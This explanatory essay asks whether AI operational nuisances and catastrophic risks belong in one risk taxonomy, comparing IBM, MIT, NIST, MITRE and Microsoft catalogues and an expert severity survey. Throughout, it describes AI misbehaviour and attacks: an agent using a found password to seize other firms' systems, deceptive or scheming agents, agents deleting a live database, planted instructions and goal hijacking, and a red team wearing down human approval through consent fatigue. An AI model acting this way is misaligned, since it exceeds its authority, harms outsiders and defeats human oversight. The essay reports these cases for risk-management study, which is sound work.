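# Whether operational nuisances and catastrophic risks belong in the same risk taxonomy

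## What are operational nuisances, catastrophic risks and risk taxonomies?

A risk taxonomy sorts the things that could go wrong into named classes. Companies, standards bodies and researchers have published many for artificial intelligence (AI), and some list wasted computing, delay and extra cost alongside hazards that could kill very large numbers of people. Organisations use these taxonomies to decide what to look for and guard against, so it matters whether combining these risks distorts their decisions, and what they would lose by keeping separate lists.

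A company that buys its supplies through an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself) might record two entries about the agent. In the first, the looping query, the agent repeatedly sends the same useless request to a price database and adds a few hundred dollars to the month's computing bill. In the second, the takeover, the agent finds a password in a supplier's message and uses it to control other firms' warehouse and payment systems without authorisation.

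The looping query closely resembles a risk in IBM's public catalogue of AI risks. The catalogue page *Redundant actions risk for AI* (2025) covers agents that repeat the same action without progress, wasting computation and raising costs.

### Four dimensions of harm

An operational nuisance is a failure that causes limited, recoverable harm, mainly to the operator. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or comparable damage to society. Both definitions rest on four factors that an assessor can consider separately: how large the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it, and whether it can spread.

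Size depends on how many people an event hurts and how badly it hurts each of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) measures harm to a person on a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. One death is crushing on that scale but far from a catastrophe, a term the overview reserves for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, and leave recovery possible. Others set a lower threshold. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic" loosely for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts the same wording. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or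 over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The looping query falls far below all of these thresholds, but an accident that kills sixty people would meet California's and none of the others.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced AI models, has a usable test for reversibility. A harm is hard to reverse if putting it right would take extraordinary effort, resources or time. By this test, a few hundred dollars of wasted computing is easy to reverse, because the company can pay the bill and fix the agent.

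Chin distinguishes risks by who bears the harm. The consequences of "internalized" risks stay mostly with those directly involved in an activity, while those of other risks spill over onto outsiders. The looping query is internalized because its harm stays inside the company, whereas the takeover harms outsiders. Chin also labels chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as internalized, which is hard to reconcile with the definition because the people killed by a released pathogen had no part in releasing it. It is therefore safer to ask directly who is harmed than to rely on the labels.

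The looping query is hardest to rate on spread. Usually the only damage is a higher bill, but IBM also mentions strain on computing resources. If several firms depend on the same price database, a bad enough loop could slow it for all of them. Chin's example is a tightly optimised global supply chain, in which a minor disruption sets off disproportionately large failures.

The takeover belongs near the catastrophic end because it can lead to very large harm, especially if one of the systems runs something like a water supply, and the company cannot tell beforehand whether it will. The takeover is not a catastrophe in itself, since security staff may notice within the hour, change the passwords and find nothing missing.

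Many risks fall between the two. Suppose the company adds three more entries. The agent orders the wrong filter for a hospital's ventilators, and two patients die. It sends a stranger the bank details of several thousand people who work for suppliers. It buys precursor chemicals for a customer who is building a weapon.

| Entry | Size of harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it | Can it spread? |
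|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping query | A few hundred dollars | Yes | The company | Rarely |
| Wrong filter | Two deaths | No | Patients | No |
| Leaked bank details | Many modest frauds | Partly | Suppliers' staff | Yes |
| Takeover | From almost nothing to very large | Depends on how soon staff notice | Other firms and their customers | Yes |
| Precursor purchase | Up to mass death | No | The public | Depends on the weapon |

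The harm from the wrong filter is irreversible and falls on outsiders, as in a catastrophe, but it is small and contained. The leak is harder to contain because the details can pass from person to person, though each loss is modest. Circumstances can also change where the same event belongs in the taxonomy. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a finance server whose failure does far more damage just before payday than just after it.

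### Why both count as risks

All five entries are risks under ISO 31000, the general risk guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected, and objectives can differ in kind and level. An older ISO vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces, gave the examples of financial, health and safety, and environmental goals, set for anything from a whole organisation to a single process.

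To apply the definition, one names an objective, an uncertainty, and the deviation that could result. For the looping query, the objective is to keep computing within budget, the uncertainty is whether the agent gets stuck, and the deviation is an overspend of a few hundred dollars. For the precursor purchase, the objective is that nothing the company buys should injure anyone, the uncertainty is what the customer intends, and the deviation could be mass death. Both cases satisfy the definition because it sets no minimum size for the deviation and no condition about who suffers. ISO meant it to be this broad, since the guideline is for any type of risk in any industry. The wording is still current because ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, although a third edition had reached the committee stage by mid-2026.

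Under this broad definition, harm to strangers enters the assessment only if the organisation has made their safety one of its objectives. A firm that cared only about profit could apply the definition correctly and record a mass poisoning as a fine and some lost customers. Koessler and Schuett list a rival definition, also from ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition focuses on the damage rather than on the organisation's objectives. It would not by itself exclude the looping query, because somebody still has to decide whether wasting a few hundred dollars is a harm.

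Comparing entries requires four more terms. Likelihood is the chance that something happens, stated as a number or in words such as "rare". Severity is how much harm results if it does happen. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The tail is the set of rare, very large outcomes.

Some invented figures show how they fit together. Say the agent gets stuck in nine years out of ten, at $300 a time. The expected loss is $270 a year. Say the takeover has a chance of one in 1,000 in any year, and that 99 takeovers in 100 cost $50,000 to clean up while the remaining one costs $1 billion. The clean-ups contribute about $50 to the yearly expected loss and the billion-dollar case contributes $10,000, for a total of roughly $10,050. Nearly all of that comes from an outcome with a yearly chance of one in 100,000. In an ordinary year, meanwhile, the company pays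 for the looping query and pays nothing at all for the takeover. (Deaths complicate the sum, since one must either count them separately or put a price on them.)

Quinn and colleagues call the product of loss and probability "exposure". They also use a loss exceedance curve, which includes rare, large losses by showing the chance of losing at least each amount of money. Their imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. Another organisation with a tiny chance of ruin could have the same expected loss.

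### Taxonomies, registers, rankings and thresholds

People use "the risk list" to mean several documents with different purposes. Koessler and Schuett treat taxonomies as tools for identifying risks, used to organise the field and help people think of dangers they had missed. Deciding which risks are acceptable is a later step, for which their review recommends risk matrices, grids that plot likelihood against consequence. A taxonomy can serve its purpose without ranking its classes by importance.

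A risk register is an organisation's working list of its own risks. The template from Quinn and colleagues has twelve fields for each entry, including a category, a priority, a likelihood, an impact, an exposure rating, a response with its cost, and an owner. Managers use the category to group entries by theme and the separate priority field to decide which to deal with first.

Senior officials in the US federal government use such registers to build a risk profile, which the Office of Management and Budget describes as a prioritised inventory of the most significant risks rather than a complete one. A legal threshold, such as the one in California's SB 53, instead marks the point at which duties to assess, publish or report begin.

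A fault in one of these may be acceptable in another. A taxonomy of agent failures has a gap if it has no place for the looping query. A register may properly omit it, provided the organisation applies its cut-off consistently. Quinn and colleagues expect many risks to have too little exposure to be worth an entry. A ranking of the ten gravest risks should leave the query out, and a threshold for catastrophic risk that included it would be a drafting error. Placing the looping query next to the takeover means nothing in an alphabetical taxonomy, but in a ranking it means that the two deserve about equal attention.

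### Flat, hierarchical and multi-attribute schemes

The company could classify its five entries in several ways. One is a flat taxonomy, a single list that doesn't mark how severe each entry is.

The company could also build a hierarchy, with the looping query and the wrong filter under "malfunction", the leak and the takeover under "security", and the precursor purchase under "misuse". *DriveSafe* (2026), a taxonomy for driving assistants built on language models, uses a strict hierarchy, with four broad domains at the top and each specific failure in exactly one place below them. This makes failures easy to count, but the company would have to choose between "security" and "malfunction" for the takeover, which fits either. A widely used taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, summarised in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), has six groups and 21 subcategories.

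The levels of such a tree run from broad subjects to particular failures, and a particular failure may be trivial or deadly. In the company's tree, "malfunction" includes both a padded bill and two deaths. A hierarchy can therefore be flat with respect to severity. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), for example, lists computational inefficiency beside value alignment under agentic AI.

A multi-attribute scheme gives each entry several labels, as the table of five entries does. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, assigns every incident one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act, one or more subject tags from 7 domains and 25 subdomains, and a causal tag. The causal tag records whether a human or an AI system caused the incident, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment, which makes eight combinations. Readers can then sort the same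 incidents by subject, cause or risk level.

Adding labels to a taxonomy does not guarantee that any of them measures harm. In 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a classification that had only the three causal questions. It gives the looping query and the wrong filter the same code: AI system, unintentional, after deployment. Even a label called "severity" may measure something else. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a two-level taxonomy of risks related to the digital identities of AI systems, rates the severity of each subcategory as Critical, High or Medium, but the rating combines impact with likelihood, which makes it closer to a ranking than to a measure of severity. A risk rated Critical could be a moderate harm that happens constantly or a terrible one that is merely possible.

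### Three questions in one dispute

"Do they belong together?" can mean three things, and a person may answer yes to one and no to the next.

Whether operational nuisances and catastrophic risks can appear in one catalogue is a question about coverage. Koessler and Schuett, who write about catastrophic risk, warn that such risks may be intertwined with others, so an assessor who considers them in isolation may miss something. That is a reason to list nuisances like the looping query and catastrophes like the takeover where the same person will see both. A long mixed list might make readers worse at spotting the grave risks, but this would have to be tested.

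To put operational nuisances and catastrophic risks on one scale, the company has to find a unit or set of grades that covers everything from a few hundred dollars to millions of deaths and is still meaningful in between. *The AI Risk Spectrum* favours ordering AI risks by scope and severity because resources are limited and the risks are not equally important. This requires some common ranking, but not a common method of calculation.

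Listing operational nuisances and catastrophic risks in one register does not settle whether they can share a budget and an owner, because the template from Quinn and colleagues names an owner for each entry separately. An engineer responsible for the computing bill can stop the looping query by limiting retries, but may have no authority over which customers can order precursor chemicals, and may have every reason to spend on the failure that appears in this month's accounts. Quinn and colleagues also want senior leaders to review all of an enterprise's risks together, as a portfolio, and at that level spending on one risk leaves less for the others. Researchers already disagree about how to spend the money. Chin cites one earlier work that calls for making catastrophe from superintelligent AI a significant research priority, and another that favors putting the resources into the risks of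 narrower, more peripheral systems.

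## Where do published AI catalogues list cost problems beside severe hazards?

IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which has the entry resembling the looping query, lists a cost problem and a severe hazard in the same group. IBM compiled the Atlas from earlier research, real events and expert advice, and its staff use it to start conversations with companies considering AI. The *AI Risk Atlas* paper sorts risks by where they arise: in what goes into a model, in the model's operation, in its output, or outside the technology. IBM's website also has a group for risks from AI agents, which contains both entries.

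### Wasted computing next to scheming

IBM lists "redundant actions" under agentic AI risks, in a subgroup for computational inefficiency. It says an agent may take them because it meets unexpected conditions, fails to reflect on what it has done, plans badly, or knows too little about the problem. The entry mostly describes an operational nuisance. Redundant actions waste computing and money, may keep the agent from ever reaching its goal, and mean that people will need more and more time to check whether agents work efficiently. IBM adds that they could lead to "potentially harmful outcomes", but doesn't explain the phrase. An agent that repeats a price query only wastes money, but one that repeats a bank transfer or an order for a drug could do real damage.

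IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* is in the value alignment subgroup of the same agentic group. It covers agents that act against human values, ethical considerations, guidelines or policies. An agent might apply a learned goal in a situation where it doesn't fit, choose its tools in a biased way, or give up its own values to work with another agent. It might also use deception to reach its goal, which IBM connects with a capacity for scheming. The harms within this entry vary widely, since a biased choice between two search tools may cost a few cents, while a deceptive agent with access to other firms' systems could cause the kind of harm in the takeover.

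IBM's pages on redundant actions and misaligned actions share a layout, and neither shows how severe its risk is. The amount of text doesn't indicate severity either, since IBM takes three sentences to explain the concern about redundant actions and only one to say that misaligned actions can harm people. The pages do differ in one label, which is "specific to agentic AI" for redundant actions and "amplified by agentic AI" for misaligned actions. The label shows how new a risk is, but a reader who took it as a sign of importance might rank the computing wasted by redundant actions above harm to people.

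IBM doesn't mention mass death in either entry, so the reader has to work out that misaligned actions could lead to a catastrophe.

### The fields of a risk record

A web page may leave out details that the underlying data include. IBM publishes the data with an open-source tool, first named Risk Atlas Nexus and now AI Atlas Nexus. IBM's *Class*, the reference page for a risk record in that tool, lists every field a record can have. The main ones are:

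- an identifier, the only field that every record must have
- a name and a description
- a concern, which explains why the risk matters
- a type, which shows whether the risk arises at input, at output or outside the technology
- a phase, for risks specific to training or to use
- a descriptor, which shows whether the risk is traditional, specific to AI or amplified by it.

The remaining fields hold dates, web links, and connections to groups, controls and entries in other taxonomies. No field records severity or likelihood.

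IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a tutorial for the tool, shows some complete records. One covers evasion attacks, in which someone slightly alters the data that a model receives so that it gives a wrong result. The record lists the type as "inference", the stage at which the attack happens, and the descriptor as "amplified by generative AI", meaning that generative AI has made the problem worse. Its one-sentence concern is that such attacks change a model's behaviour, usually to the attacker's benefit. The record doesn't include severity, so a company couldn't tell from it whether to expect a misread invoice or a car crash.

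IBM's *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) bases its concept of risk partly on a standard called the Data Privacy Vocabulary. The *Risk Extension* to that vocabulary has separate steps for determining a risk's likelihood, its severity, and a risk level that combines them. The index of IBM's schema also includes a Severity class, but the risk record has no field that refers to it.

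Other publishers have found room for the information. A schema for risk catalogues from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, includes a severity level and lets an organisation set the highest severity it will accept in each category. (OpenSSF's "severity" also takes likelihood into account.)

### Relevance to a use case

Vejsbjerg and colleagues write that Risk Atlas Nexus "identifies and prioritizes risks" for a particular application. The user describes the application in ordinary words and picks a taxonomy. A language model then selects applicable risks from that taxonomy, and the user reviews the selection. For each risk, the tool shows a definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible controls and available tests. In the example of a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice, the listed risks include data privacy, information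 integrity and confabulation (making up false information).

The *AI Risk Atlas* paper describes the aim of this step as finding the risks "most related" to a use case, so the criterion is relevance. According to IBM's *Library convenience methods*, the reference guide to the tool's functions, a user can set a maximum number of risks or let the language model decide how many to return. The function returns ordinary risk records, which have no severity field.

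Suppose the company with the purchasing agent writes that the agent searches price databases, compares suppliers and places orders. Redundant actions are relevant because the agent sends queries all day, and misaligned actions are relevant too. A language model would be right to return both and would have no reason to rank misaligned actions higher based on relevance alone. A limit of five risks could make this worse, because helping someone build a weapon seems remote from buying supplies and might lose its place to a risk that fits the description better, even though the precursor purchase is the gravest of the company's own entries.

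In the tutorial *Risk Categorization*, IBM researcher Dhaval Salwala demonstrates another function, which has "severity" in its name. The function extracts the application's field, purpose, capabilities, users and the people it affects, then assigns one of five labels that follow the European Union's AI Act: excluded, prohibited, high-risk exception, high risk, and limited or low risk. It labels a system that summarises insurance claims for support staff as limited or low risk, and one that evaluates students and decides whether they qualify for loans as high risk.

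These labels could help a company decide which of its AI projects needs a lawyer's attention first. However, Salwala's function gives one label to the whole application, so the purchasing agent's looping query and precursor purchase would fall under the same label.

### Broad classes and deliberate attacks

The MIT AI Risk Repository mixes mild and severe failures at a coarser level. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and sorted most of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They describe the risks as ranging from plagiarism to pandemics.

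The domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations has one subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, and that might deceive people, seek power or spread copies of itself. Another subdomain covers AI that lacks capability or robustness (reliable performance when conditions vary). The looping query would probably go there, since none of the 24 subdomains is about the operator's costs. So would the wrong filter that kills two patients, because Slattery and colleagues include errors with significant consequences in critical applications. Mass harm from weapons is in a different domain, on malicious actors and misuse.

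Slattery and colleagues state that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". Of the earlier documents they reviewed, more than 75% discuss AI system safety, while only 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting and 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems. These percentages are useful for finding gaps in coverage, but a subject that few documents discuss could be more dangerous than one that most of them do. Slattery and colleagues also report that 62% of the risks they coded arise after deployment and 13% before it, and they say that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity.

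*ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists wasting a victim's money as a possible goal of an attacker. In "cost harvesting", an attacker drives up the victim's computing bill by sending a huge number of simple queries, sending a few that need a great deal of computing, or planting instructions that make an agent waste resources. MITRE's sample instructions include summarising a text 1,000 times and translating a paragraph into 50 languages. An attacker may also trap an agent in a loop of assigning itself new tasks. MITRE developed *ATLAS* from a collection of attack methods that, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), came from a joint project between Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations.

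A loop that somebody caused on purpose would look the same on the monthly bill as the accidental looping query, but only the deliberate one belongs in ATLAS, because ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks. Cost harvesting isn't always just a nuisance. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* notes that the extra load can make a service slow or unavailable for legitimate users, and the harm then depends on what those users needed it for.

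MITRE also lists an attack that wastes people's time. The attacker floods a system with junk data so that analysts have to review false detections, or floods an agent with minor actions that each need a person's approval. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of work by the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. The team got past human approval partly through "consent fatigue", people's tendency to approve requests less carefully as the requests pile up. An attack that wastes a few hours of a firm's staff time might therefore open the way to a much worse one.

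At the severe end, ATLAS has a group for external harms, which covers financial, reputational, user and societal harm and intellectual property theft. ATLAS therefore lists cost problems beside harm to the public, but its entry for societal harm doesn't single out catastrophe. MITRE's example in that entry is the exposure of children to vulgar content.

Each technique in ATLAS has a maturity label of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". MITRE labels cost harvesting "feasible" and societal harm "realized". insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, an unofficial copy of the entry, explains "feasible" as theoretically possible but not publicly demonstrated. The label therefore reflects the evidence that an attack works, so an attack that nobody has yet carried out could still be the most severe in the catalogue.

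### Lists with little or nothing about cost

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't list cost problems beside severe hazards in its catalogue of generative AI risks, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1; Autio, Schwartz et al., 2024). The document supplements NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes the document as guidance for any sector, with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

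TLDR Responsible AI's *NIST AI 600 1 GAI Risk Management Framework*, a summary of NIST AI 600-1, lists twelve risks: information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation; violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias; how people and AI systems work together; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene content; and components from other suppliers.

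None of these is about the operator's costs. The closest is environmental impacts, but that concerns harm to outsiders. In IBM's tool, the exact match for the NIST entry is a risk about carbon emissions and water use.

NIST's list has no cost entry, but it still puts very unequal harms side by side. The list is alphabetical and has no severity levels. Weapons, the gravest risk, happen to come first, so a reader could easily mistake the order for a ranking.

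Microsoft wrote its taxonomy of agent failures for security professionals and machine learning engineers. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the first version, came out in April 2025. It rests on a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people work through the ways a system can fail and the consequences of each. In June 2026 Microsoft added seven failure modes:

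- attacks through plugins, tools and other components from outside suppliers
- "goal hijacking", in which an attacker's instructions quietly redirect the agent's final goal
- agents that gain extra powers by lying to other agents about who they are or what they may do
- instructions hidden in images or on screens that an agent reads
- data that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps
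- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of an agent's tools, instructions or internal structure.

None of the seven additions is about cost. This is unsurprising, since Microsoft drew them from attempts to break into systems, and a red team has little reason to report an inflated bill. The team reported that bypassing human approval was the failure it exploited most consistently, which helps in judging that failure's likelihood but doesn't measure its severity.

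The table compares the five catalogues. There are no official severity grades, so the choice of the most severe entry is a judgement based on the descriptions.

| Publisher and catalogue | Intended user | Nuisance entry | Most severe entry | Is severity recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI Risk Atlas | Companies considering or managing AI | Redundant actions | Misaligned actions, among the agentic risks | No |
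| Slattery and colleagues, MIT AI Risk Repository | Developers, policymakers, auditors and researchers | Mild cases of weak capability or robustness | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | No |
| Autio and colleagues, NIST AI 600-1 | Organisations in any sector that use generative AI | None about the operator's costs | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | No |
| MITRE, ATLAS | People who defend AI systems | Cost harvesting | Societal harm | No, only the maturity of the evidence |
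| Microsoft, taxonomy of agent failures | Security professionals and engineers | None among the 2026 additions | Goal hijacking, among the 2026 additions | Not in the 2026 update, which reports how often some attacks worked |

### Why publishers want broad lists

Publishers defend broad lists mainly by arguing that people need a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues cite the "jingle jangle" fallacies from psychology, in which people use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. For instance, one team may use "privacy risk" to mean that a model could leak its training data, while another means that a government could spy on its citizens. *AI Risk Atlas* lists a shared vocabulary among the reasons for its catalogue, and Microsoft gives the same reason for its own.

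A common vocabulary is more useful if it covers everything people need to discuss. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered only 8 of their 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. A company that relied on a narrower framework could miss a whole class of danger. The same argument supports including nuisances as well as catastrophes. An engineer who finds no entry for a looping agent may invent a name for the problem that engineers at other firms won't recognise.

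Broad lists also make it easier to translate between frameworks. A company may already have sorted its AI systems by one taxonomy when a customer or regulator asks about another. The tool by Vejsbjerg and colleagues covers nine taxonomies, including NIST's and MIT's, and the *AI Risk Atlas* paper also describes links to the OWASP list of security risks. For each pair of linked entries, the tool shows whether they match exactly or closely, whether one is broader than the other, or whether they are only related. In IBM's tutorial, a user who looks up "toxic output" in the Atlas finds two close matches in NIST's list, one for violent or hateful content, which leads to 30 suggested actions, and one for obscene or degrading content, which leads to 14.

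The same example shows how translating between catalogues can hide differences in severity. IBM's toxic output category includes profanity and bullying, while NIST's violent content category includes material that radicalises people or encourages suicide. The tool reasonably treats the two as close in meaning, but it gives no warning that a swear word in a customer chat is a very different harm from an incitement to violence.

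Publishers could add a severity rating to each entry without losing common names, full coverage or translation. The argument against this is that users should set their own priorities, because the same failure does different amounts of damage in different places. In Microsoft's example, when an ordinary chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation, but when an agent does so, it may show an attacker the tools and safeguards to get around. A single rating for "disclosure" would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

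This is a sound objection to a fixed rating, but a publisher could instead give a range, state what makes a failure worse, or leave a field for the user to fill in. Slattery and colleagues want researchers to assess the likelihood and severity of the risks in their repository, as others have done for catastrophic risks, so they don't think only users can answer the question.

### What users can do with them

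If a publisher leaves priorities to the user, a user such as the company with the purchasing agent would need at least a rough idea of how much harm each failure could do and how likely it is.

A company using IBM's tool would get a list of relevant risks and ways to detect or reduce some of them. It might then want to store its own severity ratings next to IBM's entries. Users can add their own risks and taxonomies, but according to *AI Risk Atlas* these should conform to the tool's schema, and the schema's risk record has no field for severity. The company could change the code, which is open, or keep the ratings in a separate risk register. A large firm with a risk department could do either without much trouble. A small firm that had hoped the catalogue would do this work might stop at the list of relevant risks.

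Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and use the taxonomies to inform decisions about resources. The repository suits design reviews, where the aim is to avoid overlooking anything. To decide about resources, a developer would have to supply its own severity estimates. It could read the original frameworks behind an entry, though with 74 documents this would take time. Slattery and colleagues leave the question of which risks matter most to whom for future research.

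Microsoft tells builders to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. These questions are good for finding weaknesses, but none is about how much harm would follow. Microsoft also wants red teams to treat all seven additions as mandatory, which gives them equal standing.

Microsoft's advice on human approval comes closer to what the company needs. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could affect many people or systems. Under such a rule, the purchasing agent could repeat a price query without asking anyone, but a person would have to approve an order for precursor chemicals. The company could apply the rule without first deciding how severe each failure mode in the taxonomy is, because approval depends on the action the agent is about to take.

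## Does the category of a risk show how severe it is?

Most taxonomies sort risks by who or what causes a failure, which area of life it affects, or how it happens. None of these determines how much harm follows. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's class for weak capability or robustness could include both the looping query and the wrong ventilator filter.

### One misread number in three settings

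Suppose a developer trains a language model mostly on documents that use a comma to separate thousands. When customers give it documents from countries that use a decimal comma, the model sometimes drops the comma and reads "2,5" as 25. This is a robustness failure because the model becomes unreliable on documents unlike the ones it mostly trained on.

A shopping assistant with this fault orders 25 kilograms of flour instead of 2.5. The customer sends most of it back and loses perhaps $20 on postage.

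A hospital uses the same model to copy prescriptions into patients' records. The model copies a dose of 2.5 milligrams as 25, a nurse trusts the record, and the patient dies. More patients may die before anyone notices the repeated errors.

A grid operator uses the model to add up the reserve power available for the evening. The model misreads 2.5 gigawatts as 25, so the operator leaves too few power stations running and several cities lose electricity. More has to go wrong here than in the shop, because someone must fail to question an absurd figure and the backup systems must fail to contain the shortage. But a long blackout could kill many people and cost billions of dollars, and a loss of $2 billion is 100 million times the shopper's $20.

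The harm from the same error depends on what the system controls and whether anyone catches it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a technical failure may be negligible in one industry and catastrophic in another.

### How 272 experts rated 24 categories

Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts for the severity estimates that the MIT repository lacks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and had 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

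The experts rated the repository's 24 subdomains, but each rated severity only for subjects they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely a given risk was to cause each level between 2025 and 2030.

The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. The table gives the thresholds for three of the ten.

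| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a brief local disruption |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to a power cut across a city |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption, such as hospitals unable to function |
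| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional or national collapse, such as several cities without power |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental or global collapse |

On this scale the flour order is negligible, the overdose is substantial, and the blackout is severe.

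The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. But all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for some of the risks the experts rated highest.

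| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The chance with mitigations was between 5% and 10% for lack of capability or robustness, the class that contains the misread comma. It was in the same range for AI pursuing its own goals, although the first class sounds like an operational nuisance and the second like a catastrophic risk.

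### Why almost every category might have a catastrophic tail

One explanation for these results is that almost any kind of AI failure could be catastrophic in some settings. A taxonomy groups failures by what they have in common, and the same weakness can appear in any system built on a language model.

The experts' written comments partly support this. One expert on robustness thought operational failures and poor decisions were the most likely harms, but that a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI ran national infrastructure or defence systems without a backup. An expert on toxic content thought a catastrophe from such content alone was unlikely within five years, but still gave it a small probability because countries are so interconnected.

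Categories that sound grave also include mild failures. One expert on AI pursuing its own goals gave three examples from that subdomain. In the first, a coding agent working through a list of tasks it has set itself deletes part of a small company's live database, which might cost the company a few thousand dollars. In the second, the same deletion in the US aviation authorities' passenger records would cause "mayhem". In the expert's worst case, an agent with access to a laboratory creates a deadly virus while trying to solve some human problem.

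Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a tool that anybody can buy. They didn't divide the categories further because the survey was already long.

### Why the estimates may be too high

The other explanation is that the scale and the wording of the question pushed the numbers up. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion, which are very different events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but the experts' figures also cover purely financial losses and damage to institutions.

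The financial threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because the question covers harm over five years from any number of events. The looping query has an expected loss of $270 a year, or $1,350 over five years, so about 74 million companies with the same problem would together lose $100 billion. That many is far-fetched, but a nuisance costing a hundred times as much would reach the threshold with only 740,000 companies, without killing anyone or threatening any single company with ruin.

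Some experts did add up small losses in this way. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one who called the question "severely flawed". This expert pointed out that if 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million, the threshold for substantial harm, even if everyone else benefits. (It comes to $10 million.) Saeri and colleagues had met a similar problem in testing. They raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

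The instructions may have raised the ratings further. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore reach the top of the scale in ten ways, which Saeri and colleagues accept may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which has the same rating as a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

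Several categories of risk also cause other risks. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race between developers led one of them to release a model that helped someone make a weapon, experts could count the same deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its harms belonged under other headings. These two experts disagreed about where to record a harm, which is separate from how likely the harm is. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure because the categories overlap.

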